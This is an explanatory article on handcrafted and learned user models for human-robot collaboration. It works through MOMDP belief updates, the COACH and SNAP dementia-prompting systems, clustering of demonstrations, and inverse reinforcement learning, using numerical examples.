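# Handcrafted and automatically learned user models in human-robot interaction

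## What is a user model, and what does a robot do with it?

Human-robot interaction is the study of robots that work with or near people. A factory robot may hold a heavy part while a worker finishes its surface, and a robot at a workbench may pass tools to somebody building a chair. The right action for the robot depends as much on the person as on the parts and tools. A *user model* is the robot's description of what the person wants, how they act, and how both affect what the robot can observe. A domain expert, someone who knows the task and the people who do it, can write this description by hand to produce a *handcrafted model*, or an algorithm can fit it to recordings of people at work to produce a *learned model*.

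Many useful robots have no user model. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, describe a robot that welds car parts as a person sets them down. The robot could wait for a spoken command or act on the positions of the parts. It needs a model of the person only to work out which stage of the assembly the team has reached, or where the next part will go. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, similarly distinguish personalisation from mere adaptation. A robot that lowers its voice in a quiet room is adapting to the room, since it would do the same for anyone.

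The term also has a looser meaning. In *HARMONI* (2026), which describes a conversational robot built on language models, the user model is a stored profile and a long-term memory of past conversations, which help the robot talk with several people and remember who is who. User models used for planning instead consist of probabilities and scores, from which an algorithm can calculate what the robot should do next.

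### Three screws and a drill

Suppose a person places three screws on a workbench and a robot drills each of them. Some people want all three screws in place before the robot starts drilling. Others want the robot to drill each screw as soon as it is in place, because that is faster. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) called these groups "safe" and "efficient" in a place-and-drill experiment reported in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*. The robot can see the screws but not which group the person belongs to.

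Planning researchers describe a problem like this using states, actions and a reward function. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects the decision. Here it consists of which screws are in place, which ones the robot has already drilled, and whether the person is safe or efficient. An *action* is something the robot can do, in this case drill or wait. A *reward function* scores each robot action in each state, and in a user model it represents what the person wants the robot to do. Drilling early should therefore score well with an efficient person and badly with a safe one.

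A *human type* is a group of people who share a preference, and the robot treats a person's type as a hidden variable that it has to infer. For Nikolaidis and colleagues, the preference is about the robot's actions. In much other work, the hidden variable is the person's plan for their own actions. In the assembly task of *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), for example, a worker chooses the order in which to align pairs of electrical connectors, and the robot has to infer that order so that it can push the right pair together. Other variables can be hidden too. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) uses two, the person's current way of doing the task and their readiness to switch to the robot's way. Hoffman and colleagues found that "intention" can mean a strategy, a choice of object or a preference, depending on the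 work, so it helps to check which variable is hidden in a given model.

If the robot knew the person's type, it would face a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In an MDP the effects of an action may be uncertain but the current state never is, and what happens next depends only on that state and on the action. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out the harder case, the *partially observable* MDP or POMDP. Here the robot cannot see the state. It receives observations, each of which is more likely in some states than in others, and from these it maintains a *belief*, a probability for every state it might be in. A *policy* is then a rule that assigns an action to each belief. (In an ordinary MDP it assigns an action to each state.)

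The drilling robot is between these cases because it sees the bench fully and is unsure only about the person. Ong, Png and colleagues call this a *mixed observability* MDP, or MOMDP, in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*. They split the state into a visible part, x, and a hidden part, y, and keep a belief over y alone. Each of the three screw positions can be empty, filled or drilled, so the bench has 27 possible arrangements, and with two human types there are 54 states. A plain POMDP would keep a belief over all 54, but the MOMDP needs only the probability that the person is "efficient", since the probability of "safe" is one minus that.

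For larger problems, this saving determines whether planning is feasible. Ong and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle with 12,500 possible combinations of horizontal position, depth and heading. Once accurate sensors supply the depth and heading, the belief has to cover only 100 horizontal positions. Solving a POMDP exactly is infeasible for all but small problems, so working systems compute approximate policies, which is much faster when the belief covers few states.

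### How an observation changes the belief

A robot with a policy repeats two steps. It takes the action that the policy assigns to its current belief, and then it revises the belief in the light of what it observes. For a MOMDP the revision is

b′(y′) = η · O(x′, y′, a, o) · Σ_y T₁(x, y, a, x′) · T₂(x, y, a, x′, y′) · b(y)

Here b(y) is the old probability of type y, and b′(y′) is the new probability of type y′. The robot has taken action a, the visible part of the state has changed from x to x′, and the robot has observed o. T₁ is the probability of that visible change, given the type. T₂ is the probability that a person of type y is now of type y′. O is the probability of the observation, given the new situation and the new type. The sum runs over all the old types, and η is the constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

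The formula is Bayes' rule with extra terms for change, most of which drop out in the drilling task. People do not switch between safe and efficient in the middle of a job, so T₂ is 1 when the type stays the same and 0 otherwise. Both types begin by placing a screw, so T₁ is the same for both and cancels. The robot therefore multiplies the old probability of each type by the probability that a person of that type would do what it has just observed, then rescales the results.

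The numbers in this example are invented. Before the work starts, the robot gives each type, "efficient" and "safe", a probability of 0.5. The person places the first screw and steps back from the bench. An efficient person does this with probability 0.8, to make room for the drill, and a safe person, who still has two screws to place, does it with probability 0.2. The robot multiplies each type's starting probability by the probability that this type steps back, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for "efficient" and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for "safe". Dividing 0.4 by the sum of the two, 0.5, gives a belief of 0.8 that the person is efficient. If the person had stayed at the bench, the same calculation would have given 0.2.

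### How the belief leads to an action

Suppose next that drilling the first screw now earns +1 if the person is efficient and −3 if the person is safe, while waiting earns 0. The penalty is larger than the gain because an unwelcome drill is worse than a short delay. The robot weighs each reward by its belief:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2

This is more than 0, so the robot drills. If the robot believes with probability p that the person is efficient, drilling is worth p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3. This is positive when p is above 0.75, so the policy for this one decision is to drill above that threshold and otherwise wait.

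Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the most probable state is not a sufficient basis for action, because a good choice also depends on how uncertain the agent is. Given a belief of 0.6 in "efficient", a robot that treated the likelier type as certain would drill, with an expected loss of 0.6. Kaelbling and colleagues also note that the expected reward is correct only if the robot computes its belief from correct probabilities. If safe people step back more often than one time in five, the robot's figure of 0.2 will be wrong.

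The threshold of 0.75 applies to a robot that must make a single, immediate decision. If the robot could wait without penalty for a second sign as reliable as the first, and drill only if that sign also pointed to "efficient", waiting would be worth more than 0 because it would give the robot more information. If the robot starts with a belief of 0.8 that the person is efficient, the chance that the person is efficient and gives the sign is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that the person is safe and gives it anyway is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. This plan is worth 0.64 − 3 × 0.04 = 0.52, while drilling at once is worth 0.2.

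Kaelbling and colleagues describe a puzzle with the same structure. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the prize door earns a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger, which carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. With one decision left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is behind the other one. With two decisions left, it should always listen first. Over a long run, starting from complete uncertainty, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the difference must be five.

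Robots that work with people can gather information more actively. *How to be Helpful?* (2017), which treats a user's preferences as the hidden part of a POMDP, points to communicative actions that clear up an uncertainty. *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) describes policies that also use movement to probe, in which a robot turns a shared object slightly, within strict safety limits, to draw a clarifying response from the person on the other side. The same framework lets the robot grip more softly while it is uncertain and more firmly once it is confident.

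### What somebody has to supply

A person or an algorithm must provide the numbers before any of these calculations can start. The robot's own actions and the steps of the task belong to the description of the job rather than to the user model, which has four parts.

| Part of the user model | What it has to specify | In the drilling example |
|---|---|---|
| The human types | Which types exist, and how likely each is at the start | "Safe" and "efficient", 0.5 each |
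| The reward for each type | The score of each robot action in each situation | Drilling now: +1 if efficient, −3 if safe; waiting: 0 |
| How people act | The probability of each human action for each type, and whether types change | Stepping back: 0.8 if efficient, 0.2 if safe; types stay fixed |
| What the robot observes | The probability of each sensor reading, given what the person did | The camera is always right |

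The belief update uses only the probability of a sensor reading given a person's type. This probability combines the person's behaviour with the sensor's accuracy, so the two are easy to confuse. In the example the camera never errs, so the probability that a person steps back is also the probability that the robot registers it. If the camera is instead wrong one time in ten, whether or not the person has stepped back, it reports a step back with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for an efficient person and 0.26 for a safe one. After such a report, the belief that the person is efficient is 0.74, just under the threshold, so the robot waits even though the person's behaviour has not changed. An expert who knew the workers well but had never checked the camera would get these probabilities wrong.

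Some recent robots have no such parts. They use *vision-language-action* policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and verbal instructions directly into movements. *Learning to Assist* (2026) applies these policies to shared assembly, where the robot has to recognise whether a person means to build the seat or the back of a miniature chair so that it can hand over the right tool and bolts. A network can in principle do this without a list of types or table of rewards that an engineer could inspect or correct.

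When a user model has separate parts, each part can be handcrafted or learned, and most real models are mixtures. Nikolaidis and colleagues also built a model for a task in which a robot holds a large box while a person refinishes its two sides. An algorithm found the human types in recorded demonstrations, but the researchers chose by hand the numbers that link the position of the person's hand to each type. *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, by Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, reports a later experiment that compared a "hand-coded" model with a "learned" one on a similar task. A domain expert wrote the types and rewards of the hand-coded model, and algorithms derived those of the learned model from demonstrations. In both models, however, the researchers specified by hand how observations relate to types, so the experiment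 did not test whether an algorithm could have learned that part too.

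## How does an expert build a user model by hand, and what does it cost?

To handcraft a user model, a domain expert has to fill in all four of its parts. *Modeling and Solving Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks Using POMDPs* (Gopalan and Tellex) gives a small example, a robot that helps a person change a baby's diaper. The robot can fetch a diaper, fetch ointment or do nothing. An expert builds a model of this kind in seven steps.

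1. Watch or interview people who do the task, and note the order in which they work, where they differ and where they get stuck.
2. Choose the variables. Gopalan and Tellex use the objects and their properties, the person's goal, the person's current action, the history of actions so far, and a counter for whose turn it is. The robot cannot see whether the baby has a rash, so the rash is a hidden variable.
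3. Write rules for how each action changes the variables. A rash, for instance, calls for ointment, which the person can apply once the robot has passed it.
4. Set the probabilities. In the example the baby has a rash with probability 0.5, and what the person reports is wrong with probability 0.2.
5. Set the rewards. Here every action carries the same penalty, so the robot does best by finishing in as few actions as possible.
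6. Run a planning program that computes a policy from the model.
7. Watch the policy run, in simulation or with people, find the number or rule behind each bad action, change it, and compute the policy again.

The first step requires someone who knows the users, and the next four require someone who can write in a planning program's notation. *Relational Approach to Knowledge Engineering for POMDP-based Assistance Systems* (Grześ, Hoey and colleagues, 2012) defines a "POMDP expert" as a person who can design and encode such a model alone. An experienced nurse or foreman normally cannot do this, so handcrafting tends to need two people, or one person with unusual training.

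### Rules for drivers at a junction

*Designing POMDP Models of Socially Situated Tasks* (Broz, Nourbakhsh and Simmons, 2011) focused on the third step. The researchers wrote *action rules*, which describe the effects of the robot's actions, how a person's intentions relate to their behaviour, and changes in the surroundings. A program can then expand a modest number of rules into the full table of transitions.

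Broz (2008), in *Planning for Human-Robot Interaction*, applied this approach to a robot that rides in lifts with people and to a simulated robot car attempting a "Pittsburgh left". In this local custom, a driver turning left goes ahead of oncoming traffic just as the light turns green. The oncoming driver may intend to yield or to go first, and the car cannot observe which.

Under one rule in the driving model, the oncoming driver may flash the headlights if they are off, the car has stopped short of the junction and the driver intends to go first. The rule's weight makes this outcome one hundredth as likely as an ordinary one, because drivers who intend to go first seldom flash. The researchers required the car to have stopped because the people they observed flashed their lights only while stationary.

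Broz and colleagues wrote the model's structure by hand, then adjusted its transitions using data from people interacting with other people. Such data are available before a working robot exists, but people may not treat a robot car the way they treat each other.

To test the policies, Broz and colleagues had a robot do a task with a human partner and compared the interactions with those of human pairs doing the same task. They concluded that the robot behaved naturally and appropriately. In the driving simulator, a policy that took account of time and the other driver's hidden intention earned more reward than policies from simpler models, and people rated it as more natural. The ratings are the stronger evidence, because the designers had defined the reward. The comparison supports including intention and timing in a user model. It does not show whether a person or an algorithm should write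 the model, because the simpler models were cut-down versions of the same design.

### COACH, a prompter for people with dementia

The best-documented handcrafted user model is the one in COACH, a system that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. COACH has a camera above the sink, a screen and a pair of speakers. It can play a spoken prompt, add a video demonstration, call a caregiver or wait. Although it has no moving parts, its planning problem is the same as a robot's: it has to infer from a person's movements what they have done and how much help they need.

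In *Automated Handwashing Assistance For Persons With Dementia Using Video* (2009), Hoey, Poupart and colleagues say they specified the model manually from prior knowledge of the task. They had already built two versions, an MDP and then a POMDP that they tested only in simulation. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) describes these earlier models and reports that professional caregivers judged their policies useful.

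The finished model has nine state variables, 25 actions and 207,360 states. Two of the variables describe the washing. One has eight values for the condition of the hands and the tap, and the other has six for what the person is doing, such as using the soap or drying. Together they make 48 combinations. Most of the model's size comes from the other seven variables, which multiply that number by 4,320. They cover bookkeeping and the person's mental state, including their level of dementia and how readily they respond to prompts.

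*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of the system with six residents of a care facility in Toronto. Each resident washed their hands once every weekday for eight weeks. A caregiver helped in the usual way for two weeks, COACH took over for the next two, and the researchers then repeated both phases. While COACH was running, the caregiver waited in the hallway and came in only if the system called her or she thought the resident needed her.

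Five of the six residents had moderate dementia. The group completed an average of 4.4 of the five steps without the caregiver's help when COACH was not in use, and 4.9 when it was. Their interactions with the caregiver fell from 1.7 to 0.6 per session, a drop of about two thirds, although the paper's abstract gives 60%. Performance fell when the researchers withdrew COACH after the first four weeks, which suggests that the system caused the improvement and that the residents had not simply learned the routine.

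Two of the six residents accounted for most of the gain. Two others already washed their hands almost unaided, and a third still needed the caregiver nearly as often as before. The sixth, who had severe dementia, completed more steps without help but needed slightly more interactions with the caregiver. With so few participants, the trial shows only that a handcrafted model can support a useful system for some people. It compared COACH only with a caregiver, so it does not show how a learned model would have performed.

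Of the 299 prompts that COACH gave, 152 were false alarms, and 107 of these told people to use the soap. One resident, tired of being wrongly corrected, told the system to shut up. More than half of the mistaken soap prompts came after the person had finished all five steps, mostly while they were drying their hands. Mihailidis and colleagues traced the problem to a deliberate choice in the model. Its belief that the task was complete drifted slowly back towards "hands not washed", so that the system could recover if it had wrongly concluded that the person was done. When someone dried their hands slowly, the belief drifted far enough to trigger a prompt. To remedy this, the team ended the guidance once the belief that the hands were clean and dry passed a threshold.

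### SNAP: from a video to a model

After COACH, the same research community tried to remove the need for a POMDP expert. In *SN̈AP*, Hoey, Monk and colleagues (2010) divided the work between a human factors specialist, who analyses the task, and a technician, who chooses the sensors. Software then converts their descriptions into a POMDP.

The specialist first watches videos of a person attempting the task with a human helper, then breaks the task into rows. Each row records the state of the surroundings, what the person does next, and the mental abilities they need to do it. These abilities are recalling a step, recognising an object, and seeing what can be done with an object. The technician lists the sensors, links each one to the states or behaviours it can detect, and measures how often each sensor is wrong. The software turns each ability into a hidden variable and creates one prompt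 for it, on the principle that a prompt helps a person regain an ability they have temporarily lost.

Grześ and colleagues put the method into a database with a web interface and followed one designer as he used it. He was an electrical engineer with no formal training in decision theory, and he worked from videos of people with dementia washing their hands. His final table had ten rows, including these five:

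| State of hands and tap | Ability the person needs | What the person then does | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands dirty, tap off | Recognise that the tap is off | Turns on the tap | 0.65 |
| Hands dirty, tap off | See that soap can go on the hands | Lathers hands | 0.35 |
| Hands soapy, tap on | See that the hands can be rinsed | Rinses hands | 1 |
| Hands clean and wet, tap on | See that the hands can be dried | Dries hands | 0.8 |
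| Hands clean and wet, tap on | Recognise that the tap is on | Turns off the tap | 0.2 |

The expert's first draft had only six rows. It had one row for lathering dirty hands and another for turning on the tap, but it didn't account for situations where either action was possible. The software found the overlap, split the rows and prompted him for the probability of each alternative.

He also had to supply numbers for each ability. A person who has lost the ability to recognise that the tap is off regains it at the next step with probability 0.5 if the system does nothing and 0.95 if it prompts. That prompt carries a penalty of 1, while "see what can be done" prompts carry a penalty of 0.5. Grześ and colleagues advise a higher penalty for recognition prompts because people find them more intrusive. The reward for finishing is 15, with a further 3 for clean hands.

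When the designer ran the policy in simulation, it produced one prompt too many. The system's belief that the person had finished was 0.93, but the planner calculated a slightly higher value for another prompt (350.46) than for doing nothing (350.35). He raised the cost of that prompt from 0.5 to 0.55, and the system stayed silent. In a live run, in which he played a person with dementia, the system again gave an unnecessary message at the end, and Grześ and colleagues recommend the same fix. A policy can thus depend closely on numbers that nobody has measured. The designer set this cost only by adjusting it until the system did what he wanted.

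SNAP also assumes that people fail to do the expected thing only because they lack an ability, and adjusting the costs would not fix this. In the earlier COACH trial, one woman with moderate dementia regularly skipped the soap. When the system prompted her, she would often reply, "No thank you, I don't want to." She had understood the prompt, but a model with no variable for unwillingness would have to treat her refusal as forgetfulness and keep prompting her.

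### Measured and asserted costs

Grześ and colleagues give the most definite figures for expert time. Using their database, a biomedical engineer with limited experience of POMDPs coded a factory task in about six hours. In the task, a worker with Down's syndrome packs chocolates into a toy first aid kit. Manually coding an earlier handwashing system, which Grześ and colleagues describe as a smaller task, took more than six months.

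The engineer's six hours show that modelling a new task need not take months once somebody has built a suitable tool, at least if the task resembles those the tool was built for. Comparing them with the earlier six months is not a fair measure of the method's speed, because the handwashing team was working out how to model such a task at all, while the engineer only had to fill in a ready-made structure. The two jobs also involved different people and different tasks. The handwashing system went on to a trial with four users, whereas Grześ and colleagues tested the factory models only in simulation.

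Other accounts are vaguer. Hoey, Monk and colleagues write that technology designers specified COACH by hand "over a number of years", in consultation with people with dementia and their caregivers. They also say that each new task requires "substantial" re-engineering. Both statements are credible because they come from people who had done the work, but neither includes the number of hours. Hoey, Monk and colleagues also had a reason to stress the effort, since they were introducing a method meant to reduce it.

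Some papers do not describe the expert's work at all. *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* (2022) describes a planner that predicts what a person will do while cooking pasta with a robot. The paper assumes that a "domain modeler" has already supplied both partners' abilities, initial beliefs and tasks.

The model's growth is easier to measure than the expert's time because it can be calculated. Each new variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values that variable can take.

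| Model | Variables that describe the person | States |
|---|---|---|
| Diaper changing | Goal, current action, history of actions | 14 |
| Diaper changing, where the robot must ask about ointment | The same | 35 |
| Factory kit (each of six models) | Abilities, current behaviour | About 5,000 |
| COACH | Level of dementia, responsiveness, current behaviour and others | 207,360 |
| Pittsburgh left | Intention, position, speed, headlights | 972,000 |

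The number of states for the Pittsburgh left is the product of the sizes of its ten variables. Without the clock, which has 60 values, it would be 16,200. Broz had to merge time steps so that a computer could solve the models. In the diaper task, keeping track of the robot's own questions increases the number of states from 14 to 35. Gopalan and Tellex note that one standard family of planning programs takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, so this small addition would make planning about 16 times slower.

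For COACH, a complete table of transitions from every state to every other under each of the 25 actions would contain more than a trillion probabilities, so no expert fills it in entry by entry. The expert instead assumes that each variable depends on only a few others. The SNAP handwashing model has six abilities with five numbers each, or 30 numbers. Apart from the sensors, it needs only a few more for the rewards and for the cases in which a person might do either of two things. These independence assumptions make handcrafting practical, but the expert has to judge whether they are true.

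Each human type also adds work, because it needs its own reward scores. The drilling task in the previous section has 27 arrangements of the screws and two robot actions, so a full reward table needs 54 scores for each type. A third type, such as people who want the robot to start after the second screw, would add another 54. An expert can shorten the table with general rules, but still has to find out what the new group wants. None of the projects described here reports how long it takes to add a type.

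Researchers on *socially assistive robots*, which help people mainly through conversation and encouragement, often describe the problem as one of designing for individual users. According to *Improving through Interaction* (2026), developers cannot realistically design a system for each user, and earlier attempts to adapt robots often required researchers to make the changes themselves. The claim is plausible, particularly for users as varied as children with learning differences and people with limited mobility, but it is an assertion. The six hours that Grześ and colleagues report suggest that the effort required depends heavily on the tools.

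### When therapists and novices specify the behaviour

Grześ and colleagues hoped that health professionals, caregivers and family members would eventually build prompting systems themselves, but the two designers in their demonstrations were engineers. More recent work gives people without engineering training a role, though usually a narrower one than writing a user model.

In therapy for neurodivergent children, a hidden person commonly operates the robot by remote control. *Towards Emotion Co-regulation with LLM-powered Socially Assistive Robots* (2025) calls this unsustainable because of the cost and time involved, but it cites other work for this claim and measures neither. It also describes an alternative, *supervised autonomy*, in which a therapist, psychologist or teacher sets specific goals and the robot pursues them on its own.

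*Robo-Blocks* (2026) lets novices program a social robot's behaviour, starting from a story about the interaction and using suggestions from a language model. This produces a program for the robot to run, not a description of the person it will meet. *Improving through Interaction* cites studies in which users chose a robot's voice, personality or gestures, or the difficulty of a task, and notes that such choices can make them more willing to accept the system.

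All of these arrangements save expert time by asking people for goals and preferences, which they can readily supply. But goals and preferences determine only the rewards. After a therapist sets a goal, an engineer still has to estimate the probabilities, or obtain them from data: how likely a particular child is to answer, turn away or fall silent, and how often the camera will mistake one of these responses for another.

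## How does a robot learn a user model from data, and what does that cost?

Instead of asking an expert for these numbers, an engineer can have an algorithm estimate them from *demonstrations*, recordings of people doing the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues describe a pipeline that does this in four steps:

1. Sort the demonstrations into groups of people who work alike. Each group becomes a human type.
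2. Decide how many groups there are.
3. Infer a reward function for each group from what its members did.
4. Put the types and rewards into a MOMDP and compute the robot's policy.

A demonstration has to show both what the person does and what they want the robot to do. For the place-and-drill task, Nikolaidis and colleagues got this information by swapping the roles, so that the robot placed the screws and the person drilled them whenever they liked. Eighteen people did this three times each, giving 54 demonstrations.

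### Sorting demonstrations into types

With P for placing a screw and D for drilling one, an efficient person's demonstration is P D P D P D and a safe person's is P P P D D D. These sequences leave out any waiting and don't show which screw is being placed or drilled.

The clustering algorithm describes each type by a *transition matrix*, a table that gives the probability of each action given the action before it. The probability of a demonstration x with l actions is

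P(x; θ) = Σ_z P(z) · Π_{j=2…l} θ_z(x_j | x_{j−1})

Here P(z) is the probability of type z before anyone has seen the person work, θ_z is the matrix for that type, and x_j is the j-th action. The product multiplies the probabilities of all the steps from one action to the next, and the sum runs over the types.

The algorithm can't group the demonstrations without the matrices, which it calculates from the groups, so *hard expectation-maximization* starts with random matrices and repeats two steps. It assigns each demonstration to the type that makes it most probable, then recalculates each type's matrix by counting transitions in the demonstrations assigned to that type. It stops when the assignments no longer change. The method is called "hard" because it assigns each demonstration wholly to one type, whereas a soft version would divide it among several.

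Suppose the random start produces an "alternating" matrix, in which the next action differs from the last with probability 0.6, and a "repeating" matrix, in which it differs with probability 0.4. The action changes five times in P D P D P D, so this demonstration has probability 0.6⁵ = 0.078 under the alternating matrix and 0.4⁵ = 0.010 under the repeating one. P P P D D D has one change and four repeats, which gives 0.6 × 0.4⁴ = 0.015 under the alternating matrix and 0.4 × 0.6⁴ = 0.052 under the repeating one. The algorithm therefore puts the two demonstrations in different groups and counts the transitions in each:

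| Transition | Efficient: count | Efficient: probability after adding one | Safe: count | Safe: probability after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, then P | 0 | 1/5 | 2 | 3/5 |
| P, then D | 3 | 4/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| D, then P | 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| D, then D | 0 | 1/4 | 2 | 3/4 |

When the algorithm repeats the assignment step with the raw counts, each demonstration has probability zero under the other type's matrix, so the assignments stay the same and the algorithm stops.

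Now a new person demonstrates P D P P D D, drilling one screw early and leaving the other two to the end. The raw counts give this sequence zero probability under both types, because the efficient demonstration never has two placements in a row, the safe one never has a placement after a drill, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The robot cannot form a belief about the person's type, because rescaling the probabilities would mean dividing zero by zero.

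A common remedy is to add one to every count before calculating the probabilities, as in the table. The new sequence then has these probabilities:

Efficient: 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/5 × 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.024

Safe: 2/5 × 1/4 × 3/5 × 2/5 × 3/4 = 0.018

If the types were equally likely beforehand, the belief in "efficient" is 0.024 / 0.042, or about 0.57.

With so little data, the belief depends heavily on the number added to every count. Adding 0.1 instead of one gives a belief of 0.27 that the person is efficient, so the robot would conclude that the same person is probably safe. The new sequence contains two kinds of transition that the efficient demonstration lacks and only one that the safe demonstration lacks, so a smaller addition reduces the sequence's probability more under "efficient" than under "safe".

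In their tests, Nikolaidis and colleagues used three demonstrations from each new person to set the robot's starting belief. Three demonstrations of P D P P D D would raise the belief from 0.57 to only 0.70, below the 0.75 threshold at which the robot in the first section would drill.

### Choosing the number of types

More types always allow a closer fit to the demonstrations, up to the point where every demonstration has its own. For the drilling task, Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore used the *Bayesian information criterion*, which subtracts a penalty for complexity:

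BIC = log-likelihood − (K/2) · log n

Here n is the number of demonstrations and K is the number of free parameters. With k types and |A| possible actions, K = k · |A| · (|A| − 1). For the two demonstrations above, one shared matrix scores −7.3 and two separate matrices score −4.7, so the criterion selects two types.

The researchers tried every number of types from two to ten, with 20 random starts for each because a poor start can lead to a poor grouping. The result was always two types, but since the range began at two, this method could not have shown that everybody wanted the same thing.

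The list of actions also affects how many types are worth adding. If an engineer distinguishes seven actions (three placements, three drills and a wait), each type has 42 free parameters. With 54 demonstrations, a third type would then have to improve the log-likelihood by about 84 to be worth adding. With only P and D, the required improvement would be about 4.

For the later box-refinishing task, Nikolaidis and colleagues instead added types until adding another no longer made the groups noticeably tighter.

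### Inferring what each type wants

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour. The pipeline uses an algorithm from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). Abbeel and Ng wanted to avoid the repeated manual adjustment that the SNAP designer had to do.

The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation. In a driving task these might include which lane the car is in and whether it has just hit another car. If φ(s) is the list of features in state s and w is the list of weights, the reward is w · φ(s). The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the totals that each feature reaches, on average, when the robot follows that policy:

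μ(π) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t) | π ]

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less. For the people of type z, the algorithm estimates the same totals from their n_z demonstrations:

μ̂_z = (1/n_z) · Σ_i Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t⁽ⁱ⁾)

It then searches for a policy with matching totals:

1. Start with a random policy and estimate its feature expectations by simulation.
2. Mix the policies found so far so that their feature expectations come as close as possible to the demonstrators'. Set the weights w to point from this mixture towards the demonstrators.
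3. Stop if the remaining distance is small enough: ‖μ̂_z − μ(π̃)‖₂ ≤ ε, where π̃ is the mixture.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w · φ(s), estimate its feature expectations, and return to step 2.

Matching totals is enough because a policy's expected reward is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same totals earn the same expected reward whatever the true weights are. If the totals differ by at most ε, so do the expected rewards, provided the weight vector has length at most 1. Abbeel and Ng can therefore guarantee performance close to the demonstrator's without knowing the demonstrator's true weights.

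The learned reward depends on which features the engineer chooses. Suppose the only feature is the number of holes drilled. Both demonstrations in the example include three, so the algorithm gives both types the same reward, and the robot will treat safe and efficient people alike even when it knows a person's type. A better feature is "drilled while a screw is still unplaced". Without discounting, its total is 2 for the efficient demonstration and 0 for the safe one.

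Suppose the random starting policy drills early once per job on average. For the efficient type, the target is 2, which is above that average, so the weight is +1. The best policy for that reward drills at every chance and reaches the target, so the algorithm stops. For the safe type, the target is 0, so the weight is −1, and the best policy waits until all the screws are in place.

These weights show what each type prefers, but not how much worse an unwelcome drill is for a safe person than a delay is for an efficient one, because the algorithm handles the types separately and scales each set of weights to length 1. With the handwritten rewards of +1 and −3 in the first section, the robot drilled only when its belief in "efficient" was above 0.75. With +1 and −1, the threshold falls to 0.5. The belief for the new person in the clustering example was 0.57, so a robot with the learned rewards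 would drill and one with the handwritten rewards would wait. The scale would not matter for one person alone, since multiplying all the rewards by three changes no decision, but it matters here because the robot averages rewards over people of different types.

A MOMDP also needs a single reward function for each type, while Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies to the mixture of policies. Nikolaidis and colleagues chose the reward function in two ways that are reasonable but not covered by the guarantee. In the drilling study, they averaged the weights from the second half of the iterations. In the box study, they took the reward behind the policy with the largest share in the mixture.

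The last stage is ordinary planning. Nikolaidis and colleagues used SARSOP, a program that saves time by considering only a sample of the beliefs the robot could reach from its starting belief. The box task had 726 visible states and four learned types, making 2,904 states in all.

### What a person still writes

Although Nikolaidis and colleagues call the learning completely automatic, each part of the user model still contains handwritten choices:

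| Part of the user model | What the algorithms supply | What a person supplies |
|---|---|---|
| The human types | The number of types and who belongs to each | The list of actions and the rule for choosing the number |
| The reward for each type | The weight on each feature | The features, the discount and the tolerance ε |
| How people act | The transition matrix for each type | The assumption that a person's type never changes |
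| What the robot observes | Nothing | The probability of each observation for each type |

The features are probably the most important of these choices. An expert who thinks of "drilled while a screw is still unplaced" has already spotted what separates the two types, and the algorithm only has to find the sign. The expert could instead list many candidates and let the data decide, but each extra feature increases the amount of data needed. Abbeel and Ng prove that their guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

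m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

where k is now the number of features. To come within a tenth of the largest possible total reward with 95% probability, one feature requires about 740 demonstrations and ten features about 12,000.

These figures are worst-case limits, and the algorithm needed far less data in the same paper's experiments. In a driving simulator with 15 features, it imitated each of five driving styles from one two-minute demonstration per style, as judged by eye. An experimenter also inspected the resulting policies and picked one. In a separate test, on a large grid, the algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when the researchers specified which of the 64 features mattered.

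A richer reward function could reduce the dependence on handwritten features. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, note that neural networks and other flexible models can express preferences that a weighted sum cannot. However, these models also make the space of possible rewards much larger, and searching it may take many more observations.

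### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. More demonstrations of the same task do not solve this problem. They proposed choosing the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives, which is a sensible way to break ties but does not establish what the person wants.

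A safe person may hold the drill back to check that the screws line up, or because they dislike a drill running near their hands. On this workbench both motives produce P P P D D D, so the robot does not need to tell them apart. The motive would matter if the person later worked on two separate panels, because someone who only dislikes the drill near their hands might be happy for the robot to drill one panel while they fill the other, but someone who wants to check the alignment across both panels would not.

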